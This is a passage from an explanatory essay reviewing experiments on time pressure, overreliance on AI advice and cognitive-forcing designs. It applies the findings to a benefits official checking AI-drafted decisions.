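In both groups, residents spent an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right. Sherbino and colleagues had similarly found in 2012 that residents who took less time tended to be more accurate. Norman and colleagues take results like these as evidence that diagnostic errors come mainly from gaps in knowledge rather than haste.

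These correlations do not, however, prove that speed is harmless. In the drift-diffusion model, slowness and error can go together even when extra time helps. Suppose two doctors both use a boundary of 1, with s equal to 1. The first has a drift of 1, so she gets 12% of cases wrong and takes 0.76 units of time. The second knows less about the disease and has a drift of 0.5, so he gets 27% wrong and takes 0.92 units. He would make even more errors if somebody hurried him. Difficult cases have the same effect as weak knowledge. So an office that finds that its slowest reviewers make the most mistakes shouldn't conclude that it can safely cut their time.

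Monteiro and colleagues came closer to testing extra time by itself in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015). Residents first diagnosed a set of cases quickly, then went back over all of them and could change any answer. They changed about 8% of their diagnoses, and their average accuracy rose from 60% to 61%. They changed wrong diagnoses more often than correct ones, but they didn't correct most of their errors when they looked at the same information again.

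### Deliberate reflection

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who worked on medical education in Rotterdam, developed a procedure called deliberate reflection, which gives doctors specific work to do when they take a second look at a case. A doctor reads the case and writes down the first diagnosis that occurs to her. She then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that are missing but that she would expect if it were true. Next she names the diagnoses she would consider if the first were wrong, and makes the same lists for each of them before choosing a diagnosis.

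In *Effects of Reflective Practice on the Accuracy of Medical Diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte asked 42 residents to each diagnose 16 cases, half from a first impression and half using reflective practice. Reflective practice made the residents more accurate on complex and unusual cases but made no difference on simple ones.

The procedure can also undo the influence of a recent example. In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2010), Mamede and colleagues had 36 residents study several cases and then diagnose new ones. Some of the new cases resembled a disease the residents had just seen but were something else. Second-year residents scored about 1.6 out of 4 on these lookalikes and 2.2 on the other cases. The residents' scores on the lookalikes improved when they went back over them using the procedure.

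The 2010 experiment had no group that took a second look without the procedure, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lists. Monteiro's results with residents suggest that an unguided second look achieves little, although those residents had different cases and training. In *Dual-Process Cognitive Interventions to Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning* (2016), Lambe and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and found guided reflection the most consistently successful of the approaches they covered. Most of those studies used written cases and doctors in training. On a real ward, a doctor can also order a test or ask the patient another question, which may be a better use of five minutes than making lists.

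The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Norman and his colleagues found that telling doctors to be careful doesn't help, and Mamede and Schmidt found that a particular way of being careful helps with hard cases. Both results fit the idea that extra time helps when it brings a person new evidence or makes her use evidence she had overlooked. The lists make a doctor use overlooked evidence, but they can't help her if she has never heard of the disease, so that part of Norman's argument still holds.

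The benefits official could use the same procedure on the drafted refusal. The March payment of €1,900 supports it, and the claimant's declared income of €1,150 counts against it. If his income were €1,900 a month, the February and April payments should be about the same, which she can check. If they aren't, she has a reason to look for an explanation of the March figure, and she will find it in the employer's letter. At 35 claims a day she would have time to do this for the difficult ones, but not at 70.

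## Do people under time pressure follow AI more?

People under time pressure sometimes follow AI more. In several experiments where people made decisions with AI advice, time pressure usually made the decisions worse, but it didn't always make people accept more of the AI's mistakes. This second effect seems to depend largely on whether agreeing with the AI was the quickest way to finish.

### Advice that appears with the question

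The clearest evidence that time pressure increases overreliance on AI comes from an online experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). The 316 participants chose medicines for a series of imaginary sick aliens, using a list of each alien's symptoms and a set of rules. In one puzzle, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and an alien with low blood pressure, migraine, thirst and bloating could take tranquillisers. The screen showed everything participants needed, but following the rules took about a minute.

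Participants worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, and some of them saw an AI recommendation with every puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the digits turned red and went below zero, but participants could keep working on the puzzle.

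Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best. Among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, overreliance was 41% without the countdowns and 59% with them. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 77% without the countdowns and 74% with them, with half a mark for a second-best medicine. People who had no AI advice were much less accurate with the countdowns (51%) than without them (66%).

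Hurried people with AI advice would earn nearly twice as many marks in the same time, which might well please an employer, but they would also let more bad answers through. They took 41 seconds a puzzle instead of 76, so in 20 minutes they would finish about 29 puzzles instead of 16. The AI's advice would be flawed on about twelve of those 29, and a person who accepts 59% of flawed advice would let seven bad answers through, compared with two or three at the slower pace.

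Some of this overreliance was people settling for a good enough answer, since a second-best medicine still treated the alien. The countdowns didn't affect every group the same way. Another group sometimes got advice with the puzzle, sometimes only after giving a first answer, and sometimes not at all. In that group, overreliance was 50% without the countdowns and 44% with them.

### Hurried habits can outlast the hurry

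Swaroop and colleagues had already given the same puzzles to 159 other people, who worked in four five-minute shifts with the countdowns on in every other shift. The countdowns made little difference in that study. Among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% in the untimed shifts and 56% in the timed ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The likely reason is that people kept hurrying after the countdowns had gone. Those who began with an untimed shift worked significantly faster in their next untimed shift, which came after a timed one. So the untimed shifts didn't accurately show how people work when they haven't been rushed.

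Practice alone probably can't explain why people sped up so much. People in the untimed shifts here averaged 48 seconds a puzzle, compared with 76 seconds for those who never saw a countdown in the experiment with 316 people, who had the same kind of advice and the same total of 20 minutes. However, the shorter shifts may have encouraged people to work faster.

This matters for anyone who tries to restore review time. Suppose the benefits office cuts its target from 70 claims a day to 35. The official has learned which pages she can skip and may keep skipping them. A lack of improvement in the first week wouldn't show that the extra time is useless. The experiment lasted less than an hour, so it doesn't show how long such habits last.

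Many other experiments test the same people with and without a time limit, so that they need fewer participants. If habits people form under time pressure persist once the limit is lifted, this design will tend to understate the effect of time pressure.

### How far people move towards the advice

With puzzles, researchers can count how often people accept a wrong answer. When the answer is a number, people can also go part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure of this is the weight of advice,

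(F − I) ÷ (A − I),

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is her final estimate. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. Recall the repayment demand for which the official would have arrived at €1,100 from the file, but settled on €1,700 after seeing the AI's figure of €1,840. Her weight of advice is 600 ÷ 740, or 0.81.

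Giving advice a high weight can be reasonable. If an adviser is about as accurate as you are and makes unrelated errors, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging the two estimates cancels out some of the error in each. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3.

Rosbach and colleagues measured how much weight 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, gave to an AI system's advice. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, which helps to determine whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half of them. In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second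 countdown.

The experts gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one genetic test. Experts who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side in 19 of 280 estimates (7%) without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it.

When this did happen, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, that the weight of advice in these cases was also higher under the countdown, at 0.65 compared with 0.58. They concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but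 not more frequent.

The evidence for greater severity is weak because there were only 19 cases on each side and the errors varied so much that an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 has a different weakness. To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the formula,

|F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|),

which treats any change of mind as a move towards the advice. Suppose an expert first estimates 30%, and the AI's figure is 40%. Two weeks later she ignores the AI and says 25%, simply because such estimates vary from day to day. She has moved away from the advice, but the formula gives her a weight of 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more, so some of the increase may be noise. The researchers also ran a regression in which the AI's estimate counted for more under the countdown and the expert's own for less,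 but noisier first estimates could produce that pattern too.

The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The AI was less helpful around the 25% line, where experts abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice and corrected only 29 wrong ones after right advice.

### Cognitive surrender

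Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking, as when using a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because it describes a general dependence on AI rather than particular errors. In their theory, AI is a "System 3" alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they believe this third system is now as influential as the other two, but their experiments all used the same seven puzzles, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

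In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, with a chatbot on the same page that they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the experiment on time pressure, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. Everyone also got one puzzle without the chatbot.

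| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users, correct when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, correct when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The 315 frequent users, who consulted the chatbot at least twice, did worse under the time limit whether its answer was right or wrong, but the limit didn't make them follow it more. They consulted it on 50% of puzzles with the limit and 54% without. When they consulted it, they followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without, and correct answers 67.4% of the time with the limit and 80.3% without. Shaw and Nave counted an answer as wrong if time ran out, so some users may have read the correct answer but failed to enter it in time.

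People under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answers nearly as often as people without it, but they got fewer of those puzzles right because they were far less likely to find the correct answer themselves. Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments and looked at the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Without time pressure, people rejected its answer and found the correct one in about 18% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in about 6%. Under time pressure, those figures were 6% and 14%.

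An official in a hurry could have the same problem. She might sense that something is wrong with a refusal, but if she has no time to find the employer's letter, she may still make the wrong decision on the claim.

Shaw and Nave also argue that people lose less accuracy under time pressure when AI advice is correct. With the time limit, frequent users' accuracy fell by about nine points when the chatbot was right, compared with 14 points on the puzzle without it. But these people had chosen to use the chatbot often, so they may differ from the others in other respects. In the pooled data, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no chatbot and when it was right. Correct advice clearly raises accuracy with or without time pressure, and a hurried person who gets it does better than an unhurried person without it. There is weaker evidence that it reduces the loss from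 hurrying.

It is also hard to tell how much of this behaviour is surrender, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves. Someone who already thinks the ball costs ten cents and gets the same answer from the chatbot will look as if she has surrendered. In an experiment without a time limit, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. But people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and those who had one got 69% wrong when its answers were faulty. That 15-point increase is serious, but much smaller than one would expect from the 80% figure.

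### Results that point the other way

Research on older automated aids was already divided. In *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), Rice and colleagues found that people depended more on an aid when they were hurried. In a related simulation of drone surveillance, this extra dependence improved results when the aid was reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore even a very reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone.

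Rosbach and colleagues contrast this with Rieger and Manzey (2022), which they cite as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance. Participants in that study had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen an X-ray of each bag. When the aid gave its advice before they inspected the bag, time pressure hurt their performance just as it hurt people who had no aid. If they had simply deferred to a reliable aid, their performance should not have dropped. When the advice came after their own inspection, time pressure hurt only the people without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either case.

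Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which people gave a first answer alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise. Giving people less time for the first answer didn't consistently make them rely on the AI more, and giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on it less.

In a newer experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited how long 129 people could look at pairs of faces. Each pair appeared for two, five or ten seconds, and participants had to decide whether both photos were of the same person. After the photos disappeared, they gave an answer, saw the result from a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer with no time limit. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers told participants this.

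People changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8% after a ten-second look. Their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to change their minds. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that they trusted the system more when hurried. They also didn't accept significantly more of its errors, but it made only two in each condition, too few to rule out an increase. With the system's help they averaged 79% correct, well below what it would have scored alone.

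### What could explain the disagreement

Much of it makes sense if hurried people give whichever answer takes the least work.

| Experiment | Where the time limit fell | Least work | Effect of hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice with the puzzle | Whole decision | Accept the advice | Accepted more flawed advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Whole decision | Accept the advice | Gave it slightly more weight |
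| Shaw and Nave | Whole decision, including asking | Answer without asking | Followed wrong advice about as often |
| Cao and colleagues | Revising a first answer | Keep the first answer | Usually relied on the AI less |
| Hua and colleagues | Looking at the evidence | No limit when answering | Changed their answers more |

In the alien puzzles, the recommendation was already on the screen, so a hurried person could just select it. Shaw and Nave's participants had to put a question to the chatbot, read its reply and type an answer within 30 seconds, so using the AI took time too. People in Cao and colleagues' experiments had already answered, and could save time by keeping that answer. The pattern fits less well in an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, where people planned missile strikes with an automated aid. Those under time pressure used the aid more often, though their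 strategies didn't change significantly. Asking for help may have been quicker than planning without it.

The luggage experiments are harder to reconcile with the other findings. When the advice came first, accepting it should have been the quickest option, yet a time limit still hurt performance. This may be partly because people can form an opinion about a bag in a second or two, but can't solve an alien puzzle that quickly. They may therefore trust their own impression of the bag even when they are in a hurry.

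The studies also use "reliance" to mean different things. Swaroop and colleagues measure the share of the AI's flawed advice that people accepted. The 7% in the pathology experiment is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it will look small even if experts accept many of the AI's mistakes. Hua and colleagues count changed answers, but people may change an answer because they trust the AI or because they doubt themselves.

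Measuring directly how much people check would help. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had people uncover parts of an X-ray with a mouse, which recorded how much of the bag they looked at before deciding. An office could similarly record whether its officials open the last page of a file.

The benefits official is most like the people who saw advice with each alien puzzle. She sees the draft when she opens the claim. Approving it takes one click, while rejecting it means reading more and writing a new letter. If the explanation above is right, a higher target should make her more likely to approve the draft.

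Newer AI systems could make this worse. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but its age matters little because the researchers planted its errors. The high error rate matters more. The AI's advice was flawed on 40% of the alien puzzles and about half of the chatbot puzzles, which gave attentive participants good reason to be suspicious. An official whose system is wrong once in a hundred drafts has much less reason to suspect any one of them. The participants also had all the evidence on one screen, while she needs more than six minutes just to read the file, so accepting the AI's work unchecked would save her far more time than it saved them.

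## Does slowing people down improve their checking of AI?

Slowing people down usually makes them reject more of an AI's mistakes, but it can also make them reject more of its correct answers. In two of the main experiments, people's overall accuracy hardly changed. Whether slowing people down is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, and on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

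### When slowing down pays

Suppose that the benefits official has only two options, to approve a drafted decision or to reverse it. Reversing a wrong draft then always gives the right decision. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, let R be the share of correct drafts she approves, and let W be the share of wrong drafts she approves, which is her overreliance. Then

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W).

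The first part counts the correct drafts she approves, and the second counts the wrong drafts she reverses. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues used this formula in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) to work out how people should divide limited time among decisions.

Say that 90% of the drafts are correct. When she works quickly, she approves 95% of the correct drafts and 80% of the wrong ones, so 87.5% of her decisions are right. The office then makes her slow down. She becomes more sceptical of every draft, and now approves 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. She catches many more errors than before, yet her accuracy falls to 86%. Out of 1,000 drafts, she would get these results:

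| | Wrong drafts approved | Correct drafts reversed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything unread | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Checking quickly | 80 | 45 | 87.5% |
| Checking slowly | 50 | 90 | 86% |

When she slows down, she catches 30 more wrong drafts but also reverses 45 more correct ones. That is an improvement only if approving a wrong draft does more than 1.5 times as much harm as reversing a correct one. It probably does when the draft is a refusal, because a tenant may lose his home over a wrong refusal, while a wrong grant costs the office some money until somebody notices.

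Approving every draft unread is more accurate than either quick or slow checking, so an office that judged a reviewer by accuracy alone would reward her for not reading the drafts. Slow checking is better than approving everything only if missing an error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as reversing a correct draft. At these rates, quick checking is never the best of the three options, however much harm each kind of error does.

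More generally, if slowing down lowers R by r and W by w, accuracy rises only if

w ÷ r > p ÷ (1 − p).

When 90% of drafts are correct, W has to fall more than nine times as much as R for slowing down to help. In the example it fell six times as much. The threshold rises from 3 for a system that is right 75% of the time to 99 for one that is right 99% of the time, so better AI makes slowing down harder to justify. If the official's R and W changed as in the example but the system were right 99% of the time, a missed error would have to be more than 16.5 times as harmful as a wrongly reversed draft to justify slowing down.

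But R doesn't have to fall. If she uses the extra time to find out which drafts are right, she may approve more of the correct ones and fewer of the wrong ones, which would improve her accuracy however good the AI is. The formula leaves out the time she spends, which the office would still have to count.

### Making people think before they accept advice

"Cognitive forcing" is a term from medicine for designs that make a person think before settling on an answer, such as checklists or a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three such designs with AI advice. One made people wait 30 seconds for the advice, with a message that the AI was processing the image. Another made them answer before seeing the advice and then let them revise their answer. The third hid the advice until they clicked a button.

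The 199 participants were shown photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. For comparison, participants completed the task for some meals with no AI or with advice and an explanation that appeared immediately.

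On questions the AI got wrong, people working without AI picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time. People given immediate advice and an explanation did so 8% of the time, and people given a forcing design did so 27% of the time. Forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. It also reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%.

Across all the meals, however, forcing made no significant difference. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with immediate advice and 42% with no AI. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that when it was right, people's accuracy was about 72% with immediate advice and about 67% with forcing. The 19-point gain on that quarter of the meals and the 5-point loss on the rest nearly cancel out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, with the same gains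 and losses, forcing would have lowered people's accuracy by about 2.6 points.

An office can't use this experiment to choose among the three forcing designs, because their results didn't differ significantly. A wait is the easiest to install, but it may work better or worse than making people answer first, and the experiment was too small to detect such a difference.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided people by their need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of meals for which people in the top half correctly chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from 2% to 11%. In the bottom half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups improved about equally at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the top half and from 9% to 26% in the bottom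 half. This weakens the claim that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking.

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average ratings were close, though: when asked whether they would like to use the system often, people gave forcing 3.6 out of 5 and immediate advice 3.8. The clear preference for doing without forcing came from people who liked thinking, even though they gained the most from it. An employer who picks the design staff prefer might well pick the one that lets the most errors through.

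### Giving more time where the AI is unsure

Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. They first practised on 15 students, and the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. In the test, they saw the AI's prediction for each of 36 students and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. They couldn't move on until the time ran out.

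For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. People rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions, however long they had. More time therefore helped people reject errors without causing the general suspicion one might fear from Green's argument that people override algorithms badly.

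But about seven of the other 28 predictions were also wrong, because the AI had made mistakes of its own. There is no sign that extra time helped people find these. The facts about these students presumably pointed to the wrong answer, so looking at the same facts for longer wouldn't help.

The gain on planted errors is also uncertain. Each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit, and the data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from about 1.5 to 27 points from the extra 15 seconds. In a trial run, 10 seconds had seemed to be about the minimum time the task needed, so the experiment may have measured the harm of too little time more than the benefit of slowing down.

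An office usually can't give more time to every decision. Rastogi and colleagues reasoned that it should give people less time for cases where the AI is confident and more for cases where the AI is unsure. If the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, people will then spend the most time where they are most likely to find an error. The researchers tested this on 479 people, who each judged 40 students. The participants saw three facts about each student that the AI didn't have, which gave them a chance to correct it.

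One group had no AI and 25 seconds for each student. The four groups with AI had 17.5 seconds on average, which the researchers divided up differently:

| Group | Accuracy on all students | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if it was unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
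| The same, and told whether it was unsure | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Reallocating the time didn't raise overall accuracy. It helped in cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, but only when people knew why they had longer. Even then, they got 44% of those cases right, far below the 62% that people got right with the same 25 seconds and no AI.

The extra time may not have been what helped. No group learned how confident the AI was without also getting the extra seconds, so seeing the word "low" on the screen might have been enough by itself. If so, an office could get the same benefit without slowing people down.

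Extra time may have made people distrust the AI when they didn't know why they had been given it. They agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups whose time didn't depend on its confidence. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people came to think the AI was worse than it was because they spent longest on its least confident predictions. In the formula, that is a fall in R, and it led them to reject some correct answers they would otherwise have accepted.

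This scheme could also fail in the benefits office. The AI system that drafted the refusal detected no conflict over the €750, so its confidence might well have been high. The official would then get the least time, even though this claim needed the most. In the experiment, the confident errors were also the hardest to catch, and even people without AI got only 30% of those cases right. Rastogi and colleagues advise always allowing some time for confident cases, in case the confidence is misplaced.

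### Is it the wait, or what people do during it?

Making people wait gives them time to think, but they may not use it. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, that separated the effect of waiting from the effect of thinking. The researchers asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week from summaries of four sources. One group could have a chatbot write text for them from the start, and another had no AI. A third group had a chatbot that coached them but wouldn't write for them until their draft contained a position and an argument for it. A fourth group got the writing feature after the same delays as people in the third group, whatever they had written by then.

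Of the 60 people in the fourth group who received the writing feature before they finished, only 22 had a position and a supporting argument when it arrived. Another 16 still had empty drafts, so for them the delay had not achieved its purpose, at least on the page.

The delay alone may still have reduced copying. Text taken word for word from the AI made up 47% of the average essay when people had immediate access, 27% when they had to write something first, and 25% with the timed delay. However, 34 of the 94 people in the timed group never got the writing feature (14 because of a software fault), so they had less to copy.

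Afterwards, everyone checked eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Half of the passages contained a planted error. People who had been made to write first finished checking faster than those who had only waited, which is useful for an office with a long queue, and were about as good at spotting the errors. But across all the groups, people correctly identified only 49% of the flawed passages. The forcing had also taken place during the essay, so the experiment measured whether its effect carried over to a later task, not whether forcing helps people while they are checking a draft.

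A short pause seems to help in some cases. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people answered science questions alone, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final choice. After each question they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one group, anyone whose trust was above 8 had to consider the next piece of advice for 10 seconds before choosing. These people accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI and made better decisions than people with equally high trust who had no pause.

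A ten-second pause did not help people who were solving puzzles without AI, so it may matter that these people had something new to think about. They had already committed to an answer, and when the AI disagreed, they could use the pause to compare the two answers. However, each group had only about 30 people, and the experiment involved no long documents.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a 10-second wait before the advice appeared, with a message that the AI was thinking, but it didn't help. They used this wait only when people's trust was low, to stop them from rejecting correct advice, so the two results don't prove that a pause works better after the advice than before it. An office copying the successful pause would also have to know when its staff trusted the AI too much. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour but couldn't do so accurately enough, and asking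 an official to rate her trust after every claim would soon become tiresome.

The most encouraging result comes from Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. They varied how quickly an algorithm gave advice on simple visual recognition tasks. Park's thesis on these studies, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports that people with the slower algorithm followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. The delay therefore improved their judgement of the advice instead of only making them warier. In interviews, people who took part in person said they had often used the wait to think about their own estimate and how the algorithm might have reached its own. Visual tasks suit a delay well because people can keep looking at the picture while they wait.

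### Asking questions instead of imposing a wait

Another way to slow people down is to make them answer a question about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it.

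One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in taking it. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted errors.

People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the "what if" question missed significantly more, the most of any group. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that either question is better than a "Proceed" button.

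A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and between tasks, seems to contradict the first. It ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy, significantly below the control group. The order of all four groups is exactly reversed, and so is the difficulty of the tasks, with plans that contained errors now appearing easier to judge than plans without them. The most likely explanation is that this analysis counted wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, it supports asking about assumptions more strongly than the first analysis does. Until somebody confirms this, the safest conclusion is that asking about assumptions probably works better than asking "what if".

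People's own impressions were again a poor guide. They rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one, although answering both didn't significantly reduce the number of errors they missed. In separate interviews with 12 people, some said the questions made them return to parts of the plan or the source material that they had skipped. That could be a question's most useful effect. If the official had to name the drafted refusal's assumptions about the claimant's income, she might notice that it treats one month's payment as typical and look into why March was different.

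### What a slow answer suggests about the AI

A delay can change people's opinion of the AI without making them think about the decision. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies of how 1,928 people judged fast and slow predictions. In one, people imagined working in university admissions and getting predictions about applicants' success from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm. Some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause".

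People judged the colleague's slow predictions to be more accurate than his fast ones, but the algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate. In both cases they took slowness as a sign of effort. They expected prediction to be hard for a person and easy for an algorithm, so they saw a slow algorithm as struggling. The effects on judged accuracy were small. In a later study with real money at stake, people were also more willing to rely on an algorithm's sports predictions when they came quickly.

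Chatbots may have changed this expectation. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. People rated the answers as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7) than after 2 (5.8), and as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. About 31% of those who noticed a delay said it suggested that the AI was thinking or processing.

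The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues found no difference in how much people said they trusted the answers, or in how often they sent new prompts or copied text. Efendić and colleagues let people compare fast and slow predictions from the same source, while each person in Tan and colleagues' chatbot study experienced only one speed. A 20-second pause also makes a statistical formula seem broken, whereas many people now expect a chatbot to take longer over a harder question.

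Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay from the chatbot, only five described using it productively, such as by planning their next question or rereading the instructions. In the interviews about the slow algorithm, by contrast, people often said they had reflected. One reason may be that the people with the slow algorithm had their own estimate to compare with its answer, while the people with the chatbot were waiting for text they had asked it to write.

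If a delay makes people trust an AI more, they will accept more of both its right answers (R) and its wrong ones (W). If the AI is right 90% of the time, raising both rates by five percentage points would increase accuracy by four points, even though people would also accept more errors. An office might mistake that improvement for more careful checking.

This is also a reason to be careful with messages such as "AI is processing the image". A reader may use the time to form her own view, or may just expect a better answer. It would be more honest to tell her that the pause is there for her to think.

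### Would it work at work?

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Buçinca and colleagues and Rastogi and colleagues both expect their results to apply more widely, because experts also take mental shortcuts. One of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments gives some support for this. Doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, and 8% when their trust was lower. So professional training doesn't remove the problem, though the researchers didn't test the 10-second pause on doctors.

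Other evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The designs did especially badly with people who have a low need for cognition, meaning they tend not to enjoy hard thinking, and a benefits office can't avoid hiring such people. Judging the risk of violence is also much closer to professional oversight than replacing an ingredient in a meal is.

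*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people took longer to decide when the stakes were higher. They also tended to accept more of the AI's wrong recommendations, though this was a trend rather than a firm result. It suggests that worried people may spend the extra time persuading themselves that the AI is right, or may defer to it because they don't want to be responsible for overruling it.

The experiments also used AI that was often wrong. Its advice was faulty for 25% of the meals and for 42% of the students in the smaller of the two student experiments, where the researchers had planted errors. At such rates, a modest fall in overreliance can offset quite a lot of wrongly rejected advice. An office whose drafts are 98% correct would need W to fall more than 49 times as much as R to improve its overall accuracy. It would have to justify slowing people down by the harm that missed errors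 cause rather than by overall accuracy.

A 30-second wait is also far too short for reading a long file. In that time, the benefits official can read about 120 of the 1,500 words in the claimant's file. If the office hid the draft for six or seven minutes and let her read the file in the meantime, the wait would add no time to careful checking. If it locked her screen for 30 seconds on each of 70 claims, she would lose 35 minutes a day and would probably make up for it by reading less.

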